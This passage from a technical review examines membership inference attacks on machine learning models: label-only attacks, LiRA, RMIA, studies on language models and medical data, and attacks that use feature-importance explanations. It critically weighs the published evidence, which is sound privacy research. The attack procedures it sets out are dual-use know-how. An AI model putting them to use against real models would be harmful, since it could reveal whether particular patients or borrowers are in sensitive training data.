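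For a neural network the relation is only approximate, so Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested it. Their attack starts from an input that the model labels differently and moves along the decision boundary towards the candidate record, using only the labels the model returns. It classifies the record as a member if the final distance exceeds a threshold tuned on a shadow model. A record that the model misclassifies is given a distance of zero. Another version, which needs fewer queries, adds random noise to the record many times and counts how often the label stays the same. The table gives the accuracy of each attack when half the candidates are members.

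| Data | Checking for a correct prediction | Attack on full scores | Label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% (distance) |
| Handwritten digits | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% (distance) |
| Texas hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% (noise) |
| Purchases | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% (noise) |
| Visited locations | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% (noise) |
| Census income | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% (noise) |

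The label-only attacks come within four percentage points of the attack that uses full scores, and sometimes beat it. On the census data, the noise attack does no better than checking a single prediction.

Label-only attacks can need many queries. On models trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, the distance attack needed about 2,500 queries per record to match the attack on scores. With fewer than 300 queries, the noise attack did better than the distance attack, and even with fewer than 100, the label-only attacks beat the single-prediction check by four points. At the commercial prices Choquette-Choo and colleagues cite, 2,500 queries cost about 25 cents.

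This matters for counterfactual explanations, which can reveal an estimate of the same distance in one answer. A counterfactual could add a lot for an attacker who can send only one query and sees only a label, but it may add very little for one who can send 2,500 queries.

Newer attacks use fewer queries on each record but require more preparation. *OSLO* (2024) sends the target model a single altered copy of the record, designed so that models not trained on the record will misclassify the copy. If the target model still classifies it correctly, the attack flags the record as training data. To design the copies, the attacker first trains surrogate models. Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026) note in *XposedMIA* that this took 25,000 additional images in the CIFAR experiments. They also describe LoMime, an attack that copies the model with up to a million queries and then tests any number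 of records on the copy.

In an experiment by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, an image model became more vulnerable to one attack even though it overfitted less. Developers often train image models on shifted copies of each picture to make them generalise better. Doing this raised the model's test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and narrowed its generalisation gap. It also weakened the attack on the model's scores, which on its own would have suggested that privacy had improved. But an attack that queried shifted copies of the candidate became stronger, because the model had learned those copies too.

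Most of these models overfitted heavily, and the published accuracies are averages over all candidates. *OSLO* reports that earlier label-only attacks struggle to reach a high TPR at a low FPR. These experiments are good evidence that withholding scores does not prevent leakage, but weaker evidence that an attacker without scores can confidently identify someone as a member.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

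Carlini and colleagues designed their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, to compare each record's score with the scores typical for that record, in line with the theorem of Sablayrolles and colleagues. For each record, the attack works as follows.

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record in their training data and half without.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker takes p, the probability it assigns to the record's true class, and rescales it as φ = log(p / (1 − p)). Raw probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, but the rescaled values roughly follow a normal curve.
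3. The attacker fits one normal curve to the values from models that trained on the record and another to the values from models that did not.
4. The attacker queries the target model, rescales its answer in the same way, and divides the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second. A high ratio means that the record is probably a member.

Suppose that a borrower's record has a mean of 4 under models that trained on it and 1 under models that did not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. These means correspond to probabilities of 98% and 73%. The target model returns 97%, which is 3.5 after rescaling. The ratio is

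exp(−(3.5 − 4)² / 2) ÷ exp(−(3.5 − 1)² / 2) = e³ ≈ 20

The model is about 20 times more likely to give this answer if it was trained on the record. The probability that the record is a member is therefore 95% if half the candidates are members, and 17% if one in a hundred is.

For an ordinary borrower, whose means are 4 and 3.8, the same answer of 97% gives a ratio of 0.92, which is very slight evidence against membership. An attack that applies one threshold to all scores would treat the two borrowers alike.

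An attacker can use the same shadow models for all candidates by training each model on a random half of the available data, so that every record is in about half of the training sets. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10, at six minutes each, or about 26 hours of computing in total. Adding models beyond 64 brought diminishing benefit.

The attacker can also use only shadow models trained without the record and measure how unlikely the target model's score would be if it had not trained on the record either. In the example, 3.5 is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for models that did not train on the record, and only 0.6% of such models would score so high. In this "offline" version, the attacker can train all the shadow models before choosing a target record. It found 7.1% of CIFAR-10 members at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 8.4% for the full attack.

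The next table comes from Carlini and colleagues' comparison with earlier attacks. The target models generalised better than those in most earlier work.

| Attack | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% |
| Shadow models (Shokri and colleagues) | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% |
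| Separate loss thresholds (Sablayrolles and colleagues) | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.3% |
| LiRA (Carlini and colleagues) | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% |

The attack with separate thresholds has the lowest balanced accuracy of the four, but at a low FPR it finds more than five times as many CIFAR-10 members as the shadow-model attack. Researchers who ranked attacks by accuracy had therefore overlooked one of the best, which had been public since 2019. Results like this persuaded many of them to report the TPR at a low FPR, which a 2026 medical study describes as current standard practice.

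Most of LiRA's gain comes from a few steps. Separate thresholds raise the TPR on CIFAR-10 from zero to 1.7%. Rescaling and fitting normal curves bring it to 5.6%, and querying shifted and mirrored copies of the picture brings it to 8.4%. With a single mirrored copy, the TPR is 7.5%.

Experiments on explanations need this stronger baseline. In *Please Tell Me More*, for instance, Liu, Wu and colleagues first compare explanation attacks with the shadow-model attack, which finds 0.2% of CIFAR-10 members at an FPR of 0.1%. An attack that uses explanations could triple that figure and still find far fewer members than the 8.4% that LiRA found from predictions, although the two papers attacked different models.

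Results from LiRA also support the theoretical point that a small generalisation gap does not guarantee privacy. Carlini and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 models and found that some with identical gaps differed in vulnerability by a factor of 100. More accurate models were generally easier to attack.

### Strong attacks with few shadow models

Few attackers will train 256 copies of a lender's model. With only one or two shadow models, LiRA has too few values to fit its curves, and its results approach random guessing. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduces RMIA, an attack designed for this situation. RMIA makes up for having few shadow models by comparing the candidate with many other records from the population.

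For the candidate x, the attacker divides the probability that the target model gives to the true outcome, Pr(x | θ), by the average probability that shadow models give to it, Pr(x). The attacker does the same for a random record z and compares the two:

LR(x, z) = [Pr(x | θ) / Pr(x)] ÷ [Pr(z | θ) / Pr(z)]

The attack's score for x is the share of random records z for which this ratio is at least γ, a number set to 1 or slightly more.

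Suppose the target model gives a borrower's true outcome a probability of 0.95 and the shadow models give it 0.60 on average. The target model is 1.58 times as confident as the shadow models. For a random person, the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.88, a ratio of 1.02. The borrower beats this person, and the attacker repeats the comparison with many other people. If γ is 1 and the attacker flags only people who beat at least 99% of the population, the expected FPR is 1%. The attacker can therefore choose the FPR directly, which is hard to do with LiRA.

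With one or two shadow models, RMIA's TPR at low FPRs was two to four times that of earlier attacks. On CIFAR-100, with a single shadow model and no false positives, it found at least ten times as many members as LiRA. Zarifzadeh and colleagues argue that their test is also stronger in principle, because LiRA averages over the alternative records instead of comparing the candidate with each one. RMIA's advantage is greatest when the attacker can train only a few models, so it is the fairer baseline for an explanation attack that assumes an attacker with limited resources.

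Work in 2026 has moved from designing attacks towards checking what they reveal in practice. Jebreel and Sánchez found that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss. A developer can compute this ratio without running an attack, and it could serve as an early warning. But it is an average over all records, so the developer cannot use it to identify the people at risk.

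In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (*Nature*, 2026), Knolle, Menten and colleagues applied RMIA to two publicly available chest X-ray models, one trained on images from Stanford Hospital and the other on images from a Boston hospital. They used a third public X-ray model as the only shadow model, so the attack required no training and no specialised hardware. They ran it on 25,000 images from each hospital, with one hospital's images as the members and the other's as the non-members. The AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65.

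These figures show that such an attack requires few resources. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups of images differ, and argue that a real attacker would face such a difference too. But the difference means that the figures do not isolate what the attack revealed about any particular patient.

### Language models and the distribution-shift error

The same problem distorted the results of much of the early research on large language models. Few developers publish their training data, so researchers had to guess which texts were members, and many based their guesses on dates. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called WikiMIA, in which the members are older Wikipedia articles and the non-members are articles about events from 2023 onwards. A model released before 2023 cannot have trained on the second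 group, but anyone can tell the groups apart by looking for a recent date.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr tested "blind" attacks, which never query the language model, in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024). These attacks look for dates in the texts or use a simple classifier trained on the words in them. On the benchmarks examined, they did better than the published attacks that used the model. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore not evidence that a model leaks its training data.

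*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) avoided the error by using models whose developers had set aside random texts from the same collection as the training data. Most attacks then barely beat guessing. Duan and colleagues offer two explanations. First, developers train these models on enormous collections, often passing over each text about once, so a single text leaves little trace. Second, a text outside the training data may share long passages with texts inside it, which blurs the distinction between members and non-members.

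Those attacks were also weak, because training hundreds of shadow language models takes an enormous amount of computation. There was already some evidence that a stronger attack could do better. Carlini and colleagues had run LiRA on a small GPT-2 model trained for 20 passes over half a million sentences. LiRA identified 1.4% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, 14 times the rate of guessing but far below the results for images.

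Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested LiRA at a much larger scale in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained GPT-2-style models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, along with the shadow models for each attack, on text from a large web collection, and drew members and non-members from the same source. The attack clearly beat guessing, so earlier failures were partly due to weak attacks. But the AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic training settings, and many individual decisions were unstable, changing with the randomness of training almost like coin flips.

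Those results concern the initial training of a model on web text. Fine-tuning on a hospital's records is closer to the conditions in which LiRA does well, because the dataset is small and the developer may train on it several times. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) is an initial study of this case in clinical question-answering models. It argues that attacks that randomly mask or replace words are poorly suited to medical text, because doctors use a restricted vocabulary and words depend closely on one another.

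The blind attack is an easy way to check the dataset in experiments with explanations. A researcher can train a classifier on the records without the model's predictions or explanations. If the classifier separates members from non-members, the dataset is faulty and the AUC of the main attack does not measure leakage.

### Who is most exposed

LiRA's 8.4% detection rate is an average over CIFAR-10 pictures, most of which are at little risk of detection and a few at high risk. To find out which pictures are most at risk, Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to a training set of 50,000 and measured how far apart the two normal curves were for each image. The curves almost coincided for typical CIFAR-10 pictures. They were further apart for pictures from a different collection, and furthest apart for pictures with deliberately wrong labels. A model is unlikely to predict a picture's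 wrong label unless it trained on that picture with that label. The equivalent in the lender's data would be a borrower with a high income and no debt who defaulted.

Knolle and colleagues carried out one of the first audits of this kind for patients. They used seven medical datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, skin photographs, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records. For each dataset they trained 200 target models on random halves of the patients. Every record was therefore a member for about 100 models and a non-member for about 100, which allowed them to compute an AUC for each record from the two normal curves:

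AUC = Φ( (mean with − mean without) / √(variance with + variance without) )

The borrower with means of 4 and 1 would have an AUC of Φ(3/√2), or 0.98. A patient may have several records in a dataset, and identifying one of them is enough to identify the patient. Knolle and colleagues therefore gave each patient the highest AUC among that patient's records.

Averaged over all records, the attacks did little better than guessing, but every dataset contained a small group of highly vulnerable patients. Taking the highest of several estimates will exaggerate some patients' scores, but probably not enough to explain this group. The study's error formula gives a standard error of about 0.04 for a record that leaks nothing, whose true AUC is 0.5. Chance might raise the scores of a few patients out of 100,000 to about 0.7, but not to 0.95.

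Knolle and colleagues call an AUC of 0.95 or more "near-perfect", which is slightly generous. If the two curves have equal spread, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a TPR of about 22% at an FPR of 0.1%, which is still more than 200 times the rate from random guessing.

Larger models exposed many more people. On the skin photographs, no one reached 0.95 with the smallest model, and 1 in 10,000 did with the next larger one. The most capable model was a vision transformer pre-trained on 14 million ordinary images, and with it 1 in 10 people reached 0.95. That model was also the best at diagnosis. Knolle and colleagues interpret this as support for a theory that a model must memorise some rare cases to do well on new ones. If the theory is right, the gain in accuracy comes partly from memorising patients with rare conditions, which exposes them to these attacks.

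The study then examined the 1% of records with the highest AUCs and compared the share of each patient group in this set with its share in the whole dataset.

| Dataset | Group | Over-representation in the most vulnerable 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency-department records | Patients with cancer | +18% |
| Emergency-department records | Black patients | +31% |
| Emergency-department records | Patients insured through Medicaid | +126% |
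| Mammograms | Benign findings | +60% |
| Mammograms | Extremely dense breasts | +755% |
| Mammograms | Findings suspicious of cancer | +1,179% |

In the last row, suspicious findings appeared nearly 13 times as often as expected from their share of the dataset. The mammogram models were trained only to estimate breast density and never received the tumour findings as labels. Leaving the sensitive label out of training therefore does not rule out this kind of exposure.

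Over-representation occurred mostly in groups that contributed less than 20% of a dataset's records. But it correlated only weakly to moderately with group size, so group size does not fully explain it. Knolle and colleagues also warn that differences between racial groups in the mammogram data probably reflect differences in breast density.

This uneven risk makes it harder to judge how explanations affect privacy. If adding attributions raises an attack's average TPR by one percentage point, the increase might be spread across all patients or limited to a few whom the predictions had already exposed. Only an analysis of individual records, with and without the explanation, can distinguish these cases.

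### From controlled tests to real attackers

In all these experiments, the researcher gives the attacker the record and usually data similar to the target model's training data. A successful attack proves that the model leaks under those assumptions, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is safe, because a different attack may succeed. On the same CIFAR-10 models, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a loss threshold identified no members, while LiRA identified 8.4% of them.

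Carlini and colleagues tested some of LiRA's assumptions by relaxing them. The attack worked equally well when the attacker's data did not overlap with the target's, but lost some power when the attacker's data came from a different source. Guessing the wrong network architecture did little harm, lowering the TPR from 5% to 4% in one test. The attack weakened most when the attacker wrongly guessed which altered copies of each image the developer had trained on.

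The attacker may not have the complete record either. Knolle and colleagues repeated their tests on emergency-department records, keeping only 20 of the 64 features, which covered age, sex, the main complaints and vital signs on arrival, and blanking out the rest. The attacks became less successful overall, but some patients remained highly exposed. For electrocardiograms, one of the twelve signals was enough to expose some patients.

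MIT News quotes the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, who studies memorisation in clinical AI, as seeing very little risk if an attacker must already know a dozen laboratory results with their dates. Someone who has that much of a patient's file has little to gain from attacking a model. This objection is strong for attacks that extract further medical details, but weaker for membership inference when everyone in the training data has the same disease, because an attacker who knows only a few routine measurements could then learn the patient's diagnosis. Attackers may also have acquired records elsewhere. According to the same article, there were 747 breaches of health data in the United States over 24 months, each affecting more than 500 people.

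None of these experiments estimates how often real attacks succeed. Such an estimate would require knowing how many people hold suitable records, how many of them attempt an attack, and what share of their candidate records are members. A laboratory TPR is a narrower measure, but it is the one needed to measure marginal leakage.

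## Experiments on attacks that use feature-importance explanations

An attacker can look for signs of membership in the attribution scores, or use the scores to choose which altered copies of a record to send to the model. Researchers have reported success with both approaches. But few ran the same attack with and without the explanation, so most published success rates do not isolate how much extra information the explanation leaks.

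### Low variance as a sign of membership

The earliest attack, by Shokri, Strobel and Zick, relies on the way training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the training records. Far from the boundary, a small change to any feature hardly affects the prediction, so the gradient is close to zero for every feature. The attack measures how much the attributions φ vary across a record's features,

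Var(φ) = Σ (φᵢ − mean of φ)²

and flags the record as a member if the result is below a threshold.

Suppose the lender's model is a logistic regression with weights of 3 for missed payments, 1 for debt and −1 for income. Each application gets a score s, the weighted sum of its features, and the default probability is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The gradient is p(1 − p) × (3, 1, −1). The weights have a mean of 1, and their squared deviations from it sum to 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, so

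Var(φ) = 8 × [p(1 − p)]²

The applicant with a default probability of 62% has a score of about 0.5 and a variance of 0.44. An applicant with a score of 5 has a default probability of 99.3% and a variance of 0.0004. A threshold between the two variances would flag only the second applicant.

In this model the variance depends only on p, so an attacker who sees p learns nothing more from the variance. The variance is also the same whatever the true outcome. If the applicant with the score of 5 repaid the loan, the model's loss is very high, which suggests a non-member, but the variance is just as low. The attack is therefore most useful to someone who doesn't know the outcome and receives only a decision and an explanation. In a neural network the prediction does not determine the gradient, so an experiment is needed to find out whether the gradient gives an attacker more information than the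 prediction.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick ran that experiment on six datasets. They drew four samples from each dataset, trained a target model on half of each sample, and attacked all four models. They repeated this 25 times, for a total of 100 attacks per dataset. Half the candidates were members. The paper gives the attack accuracies only as charts, so the last column below records whether the attack on gradient variance beat guessing. The column before it was calculated with Yeom and colleagues' formula for an attack that only checks whether the model's prediction is correct.

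| Data | Features | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy of checking one prediction | Gradient variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 600 | 100% | 75% | 62.5% | Beat guessing |
| Texas hospital stays | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | 73% | Beat guessing |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | 84% | Failed |
| CIFAR-10 images | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | 70% | Failed |
| Diabetic patients | 127 | 64% | 61% | 51.5% | Failed |
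| Census income | 104 | 85% | 85% | 50% | Failed |

The two kinds of failure have different causes. The image models overfitted heavily and had plenty of membership information to leak, but gradient variance varies so much between images that a single threshold cannot identify members. The models trained on the diabetic-patient and census-income data barely overfitted, and attacks that used the loss also failed on them.

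The number of features also affects how well these attacks work. Shokri, Strobel and Zick generated artificial datasets with between 1 and 10,000 features and measured the correlation between the size of a record's gradient and its membership. Datasets with up to about 100 features showed almost no correlation. It appeared at around 1,000 features, where the records were sparse enough for the model to overfit, and weakened again when there were too many features for the model to fit its training data. The lender's model has three features, so on this evidence an attack on gradient variance would probably fail.

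Other explanations that trace a prediction back through the network gave similar results, and Integrated Gradients came closest to the plain gradient. The attack did slightly better when it used the whole explanation instead of only its variance. In that test, the attacker trained a neural network on explanations from the target model itself, already knowing which ones belonged to members. Few real attackers would have this information, and even with it the attack did very poorly on CIFAR-10, the census data and the diabetic patient data.

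The attack could not infer membership from SmoothGrad or LIME explanations. LIME takes seconds per explanation, so Shokri, Strobel and Zick tested it only on the purchase and hospital data, using small models trained on 1,000 records each. On the purchase data, the gradient attack also failed with these small models, so LIME's result there is uninformative. On the hospital data, the gradient attack worked and the LIME attack did not, which is better evidence that LIME explanations leak less through their variance than gradients do. Both SmoothGrad and LIME query the model on altered inputs that are unlike its training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick suggest that this explains the lack of leakage, but they consider it a defect because they think a faithful explanation should reflect any memorisation of training records.

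Shokri, Strobel and Zick ran the experiment that bears most directly on marginal leakage. They trained attack networks on the explanation, the prediction and the loss together. The combined attack did exactly as well as the best attack that used a single source, and they found no evidence that the explanation added anything when the attacker had the loss. This agrees with the theory that the loss is sufficient. But they measured accuracy over all candidates, which can hide a gain confined to a few people.

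### Deleting the pixels that an explanation highlights

Liu and colleagues repeated the test at a low FPR, with seven explanation methods and four image datasets, and again found almost nothing. At an FPR of 0.1%, an attack network that received both the loss and the explanation found 0.1% to 0.6% of members, compared with 0.1% to 0.5% for the shadow-model attack on predictions alone. They also trained an image classifier to recognise members directly from Grad-CAM's maps, but its AUC of 0.498 to 0.501 was close to random guessing.

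They then used the explanation as a guide for further queries:

1. The attacker obtains an explanation of the image and ranks its pixels by importance.
2. The attacker replaces a growing share of the pixels, starting with the most important, and records how far the model's confidence falls at each step. A second series starts with the least important pixels. Each replacement is a weighted average of neighbouring pixels, because black patches would make the image look unlike anything the model knows.
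3. The attacker does the same on a shadow model and uses a statistical test to find the steps at which members and non-members differ most.
4. A neural network trained on the shadow model's results combines these falls in confidence with the image's loss and class, and decides whether the image is a member.

Liu and colleagues expect the model's confidence to fall more for members than for non-members, because the model relies more on the key features of images it trained on. They checked this on images with a loss below 0.01, where a loss-based attack cannot tell members from non-members. The average fall in confidence still differed visibly between the two groups.

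This is compatible with the idea that predictions on members are hard to change, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, whereas this attack deletes whole regions. In the lender's logistic model, erasing two missed payments lowers the score by 6. The applicant with a score of 5 has a smaller gradient than the applicant with a score of 0.5, but their default probability falls further. Their score drops to −1, and their default probability falls by 72 percentage points, from 99% to 27%. The other applicant's score drops to −5.5, and their default probability falls by 62 points.

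The attack found 4.3% to 5.2% of CIFAR-100 members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, depending on the explanation method. Liu and colleagues describe this as nearly ten times the 0.5% found by earlier attacks. However, their attack also sends many more queries and processes the answers better, and an attacker could do both without explanations. To separate the effect of these changes from that of the explanations, they ran several versions of the attack on the same target model.

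| Attack on CIFAR-100 | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|
| Shadow-model attack on predictions | 0.5% |
| The same, with queries on shifted and mirrored copies | 1.1% |
| New method, explanations from a shadow model | 2.2% to 3.7% |
| New method, pixels deleted in random order | 3.4% |
| New method without explanations, deleting patches of similar pixels | 3.9% |
| New method, explanations from the target model | 4.3% to 5.2% |

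Most of the improvement came from the method. Without any explanation it found 3.9% of members, so the target model's explanations added between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points. This comparison is imperfect because the version without explanations deleted patches instead of single pixels. The version with random pixels is more comparable to the Grad-CAM attack, which found 5.0% of members, 1.6 points more than the random-pixel version. The explanations made even less difference to average measures such as the AUC, which was 0.935 without them and between 0.932 and 0.940 with them.

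Liu and colleagues also measure leakage by how much the attack's performance drops when it uses a shadow model's explanations instead of the target model's. But the attack did worse with the shadow model's explanations than with none, apparently because a wrong ranking of pixels misdirects the queries. An attacker without access to the target's explanations would do better to use none, so the 3.9% is the fairer baseline. Oksuz and colleagues report the figures for shadow-model explanations as the attack's main result, which understates its success.

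Another reason to think the service's explanations add little here is that an attacker can compute LIME explanations of the target model without help, given confidence scores for enough altered images. The attack works only if the service returns many such scores. It reached 4.3% with LIME explanations and 5.2% with SmoothGrad, the best explanation method. For an attacker who can make many queries, the service's own explanations would therefore add at most 0.9 percentage points.

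The share of the attacks' success due to explanations differed between datasets. CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 with similar pictures from another collection, and GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs.

| Data | Shadow-model attack | New method without explanations | New method with the target's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5% | 3.9% | 4.3% to 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
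| CINIC-10 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.8% to 2.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% to 1.4% |

On CINIC-10, the method gave no improvement without explanations, so the whole gain of 1.3 to 1.7 points came from adding them. This is the study's best evidence that explanations themselves leak. The traffic-sign results are much weaker evidence because the test used only 1,500 non-members. At an FPR of 0.1%, that allows one or two false alarms, so a single unusual image could change the result. The other datasets had 10,000 non-members, which still allows only ten false alarms, and the paper gives no error bars. Differences of a few tenths of a point between explanation methods may therefore be noise. Liu and colleagues suggest that more accurate explanation methods leak more, but their evidence consists mainly of such differences.

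Explanations help less when the attack is already strong. Liu and colleagues combined their method with LiRA on CIFAR-10. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR rose from 1.1% to 2.6% with 16 shadow models and from 7.2% to 8.3% with 256. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, precision rises from 10% to 21% with 16 shadow models and from 42% to 46% with 256. Some of these gains may come from the extra queries, because Liu and colleagues did not run LiRA with altered images but no explanations.

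The same problem affects the paper's largest gain, which came from adding its method to an attack that trains copies of the target model and follows how a record's loss changes as each copy learns. On CIFAR-100, this raised the TPR from 5.8% to between 15.7% and 16.5%, depending on the explanation method. Such similar results would be expected if most of the gain came from the extra queries, but confirming this would require a version that keeps those queries and leaves out the explanations.

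The attack did not depend much on the attacker's knowledge of the training data. When the target model was trained on CIFAR-10 and the shadow model on similar images from elsewhere, the TPR fell only from 1.2% to 1.0%. The attack was weaker when the shadow model had a different architecture, but it still beat older attacks. The target models were easy to attack, however. The CIFAR-100 model classified every training image correctly but only 45% of new ones. Liu and colleagues' attack also outperformed older ones on a traffic-sign model with a test accuracy of 91%.

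### Comparing each explanation with its own typical value

Gradient variance failed on images because it differs so much from one image to another. LiRA solves the same problem for predictions by comparing each record's result with what is typical for that record. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju, 2024) applied this comparison to explanations.

The attack reduces an explanation to a single number: the variance of its attributions, the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm), or the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm). The attacker trains 32 shadow models, with the record in question in the training data for about half of them, and runs LiRA's likelihood-ratio test on this number instead of the rescaled probability.

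Huang and colleagues took image models that other developers had trained on a large public collection, fine-tuned each on 10,000 images, and tried to identify those images. On CIFAR-10, with explanations that multiply each pixel by its gradient, applying a single threshold to the explanation variance of all images found 0.12% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, barely better than guessing. Comparing each image's explanation variance with typical values for that image raised this to 2.5%. Both attacks used the same kind of explanation, so the earlier failure on images was due at least partly to the attack method.

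The L1 norm worked best. The table gives its TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. Saliency maps are the absolute values of the gradient, and Gradient SHAP is a fast approximation to SHAP.

| Data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Saliency map | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 96.1% | 9.3% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.7% | 80.1% | 2.1% | not tested | 0.3% |
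| Food photographs | 99.8% | 83.7% | 21.0% | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| House numbers | 99.6% | 91.6% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs | 100% | 99.9% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The traffic-sign model has almost no generalisation gap, yet the attack on saliency maps was 12 times as successful as guessing. The result for food photographs is an average over 33 target models with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so the risk from a particular model could be far higher or lower than the average. Huang and colleagues also chose their training settings partly by how well the attacks worked, so the figures describe models that were favourable to an attacker.

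The difference between the variance and the L2 norm probably has little to do with what the explanation contains. For an explanation with d features,

average squared deviation = (L2 norm)² ÷ d − (mean attribution)²

If the positive and negative attributions in an image roughly cancel out, their mean is close to zero and their variance is roughly the squared norm divided by a constant, so the variance and the norm carry the same information. Yet on CIFAR-10, the attack found 7.8% of members using the norm and 2.5% using the variance. The variance probably did worse because squaring stretches out the large values, so a normal curve fits them badly. Carlini and colleagues had rescaled the model's probabilities to avoid a similar problem.

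Huang and colleagues compared their attacks with a version of LiRA that uses the loss, on one dataset, one model and one type of explanation. The attack that used the L1 norm identified 9.3% of CIFAR-10 members, and the attack that used the loss identified 5.4%. This suggests that an explanation can help an attacker more than the loss does, contrary to what Shokri, Strobel and Zick found.

The comparison does not measure marginal leakage, because Huang and colleagues never gave an attacker both the explanation and the loss. They leave that as an open question. The gain from adding the explanation could be as small as four points if it exposes the same images as the loss, and larger if it exposes different ones. The baseline may also have been weak. The paper describes it as using the cross-entropy loss, which clusters near zero when a model classifies every training image correctly. If Huang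 and colleagues fitted normal curves to this loss without rescaling it, they omitted a step that matters a great deal in the original LiRA.

Huang and colleagues present their attacks as more threatening than LiRA because they do not require the record's true label. That is true of reading the target model's explanation, but half of the shadow models must train on the record, which requires a label. Shokri, Strobel and Zick had rejected per-record thresholds for this reason. An attacker could guess the label from the target model's prediction, which would be right for almost every member of these training sets. But if the target model misclassified a non-member, the shadow models would train on the wrong label, and Huang and colleagues did not test how much this matters.

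Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP leaked less than saliency maps in every test. For 200 images, Integrated Gradients took 13 minutes to compute and Gradient SHAP took 6, compared with about one minute for saliency maps. The attacker has to compute explanations for every shadow model, so the slower methods also slow the attack down.

### Using explanations to save queries

Explanations may be more useful to an attacker who sees only the predicted label. The distance attack of Choquette-Choo and colleagues can need thousands of queries per record. An image has thousands of pixels, most of which have little effect on the prediction.

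*Label-Only Membership Inference Attack Based on Model Explanation* (Ma, Zhai and colleagues, 2024) uses feature attributions to choose which pixels to alter. The attacker can then find the model's decision boundary sooner and use it to approximate the probabilities that the service does not return. The paper tests the attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits.

As with counterfactuals, the marginal leakage depends on how many queries the attacker can make. It also depends on where the pixel ranking comes from. An attacker who computes the ranking on a shadow model gains nothing from the service's explanations, so switching them off would not weaken the attack.

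### The attack in DeepLeak

The highest published figures come from DeepLeak, a toolkit that Ben Hmida and colleagues released in January 2026 for measuring and reducing leakage from 15 explanation methods. Its attack uses only the attributions, not the label or the confidence score. A neural network is trained on attributions from one shadow model to distinguish members from non-members.

The attack mostly failed with ordinary shadow data. Ben Hmida and colleagues then kept the shadow model's members from the same distribution as the target's training data but drew its non-members from a different one. The table gives the TPR on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1%. The shadow model's training images were a subset of the target model's in the third column and had no overlap with them in the last.

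| Explanation | Ordinary shadow data | Changed non-members, overlapping training data | Changed non-members, separate training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.07% | 10.38% | 5.72% |
| VarGrad | 0.10% | 6.78% | 8.95% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.52% | 4.88% | 5.20% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11% | 0.95% | 0.93% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52% | 6.70% | 5.46% |
| SHAP | 0.41% | 5.04% | 5.20% |
| LIME | 0.37% | 10.26% | 4.60% |

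VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, and Grad-CAM++ is a refinement of Grad-CAM.

The overlap in the third column gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage, because the shadow model had trained on some of the target's training images. Without the overlap, in the last column, the average TPR falls only from 6.4% to 5.2%, so the overlap accounts for little of the attack's success. But individual results moved by several points in both directions, which suggests that much of the difference between explanation methods is noise.

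Ben Hmida and colleagues also ran each attack with 20 random seeds and reported the best result, which exaggerates what an attacker should expect from a single attempt. But this does not explain the results by itself. With 10,000 non-members, the best of 20 attacks that guess at random would typically find about 0.2% of members, far below most of the figures in the last two columns.

The changed non-members are a more serious problem. An attack network trained on CIFAR-10 members and non-members from another dataset can succeed in training by learning to recognise CIFAR-10 pictures. The meaning of its later success depends on the non-members in the final test, and the paper allows two interpretations.

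In the first case, the final test used ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures for both groups. This is consistent with the appendix, which lists 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images for the target model, together all of CIFAR-10. Recognising CIFAR-10 pictures would then not help the attack, so it must have detected something about membership. Training on images from outside CIFAR-10 may have given the attack a clearer contrast between pictures that a model fits well and pictures that it fits badly.

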